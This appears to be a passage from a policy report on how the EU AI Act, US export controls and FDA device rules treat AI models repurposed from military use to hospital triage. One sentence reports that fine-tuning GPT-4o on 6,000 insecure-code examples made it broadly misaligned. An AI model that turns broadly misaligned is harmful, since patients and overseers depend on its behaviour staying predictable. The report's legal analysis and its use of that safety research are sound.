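However, an initial provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The duty may also not cover a vendor that has sold only to armies, because the Act excludes those sales. If the vendor supplies a model for use in a hospital's high-risk system, a separate rule requires a written agreement on information and technical access. The amendments added fines for breaking either rule.

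Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind many assistants. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, a developer who fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of a new one once the fine-tuning uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the underlying test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

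A hospital's fine-tuning would almost certainly fall far below the threshold. But the computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's dispositions change. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments set these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including emergency dispatch and patient triage |
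| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules cover older systems for private users only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A private clinic that starts using a repurposed triage model in early 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years.

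It is less clear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### Export controls and changed use in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, may matter more for a military model, because they restrict the sharing of technical data about weapons and other defence equipment. Giving such data to a foreign national counts as an export even within the United States.

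Under export controls, a developer whose model could reproduce controlled data from its training might need permission before publishing the weights or giving them to a hospital with foreign staff. A civilian purpose would not by itself remove the restriction. It is less clear how the rules apply to a model that was trained on controlled documents but can't reproduce them. Export controls govern who receives the model, so compliance is not evidence of how it will behave in a hospital.

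The closest US rule on changed use is in medical-device law. A major change to the intended use of a device already on the market generally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration. If triage software built on a targeting model counted as a medical device, its vendor would have to start from the beginning, because the model would have no earlier medical clearance.
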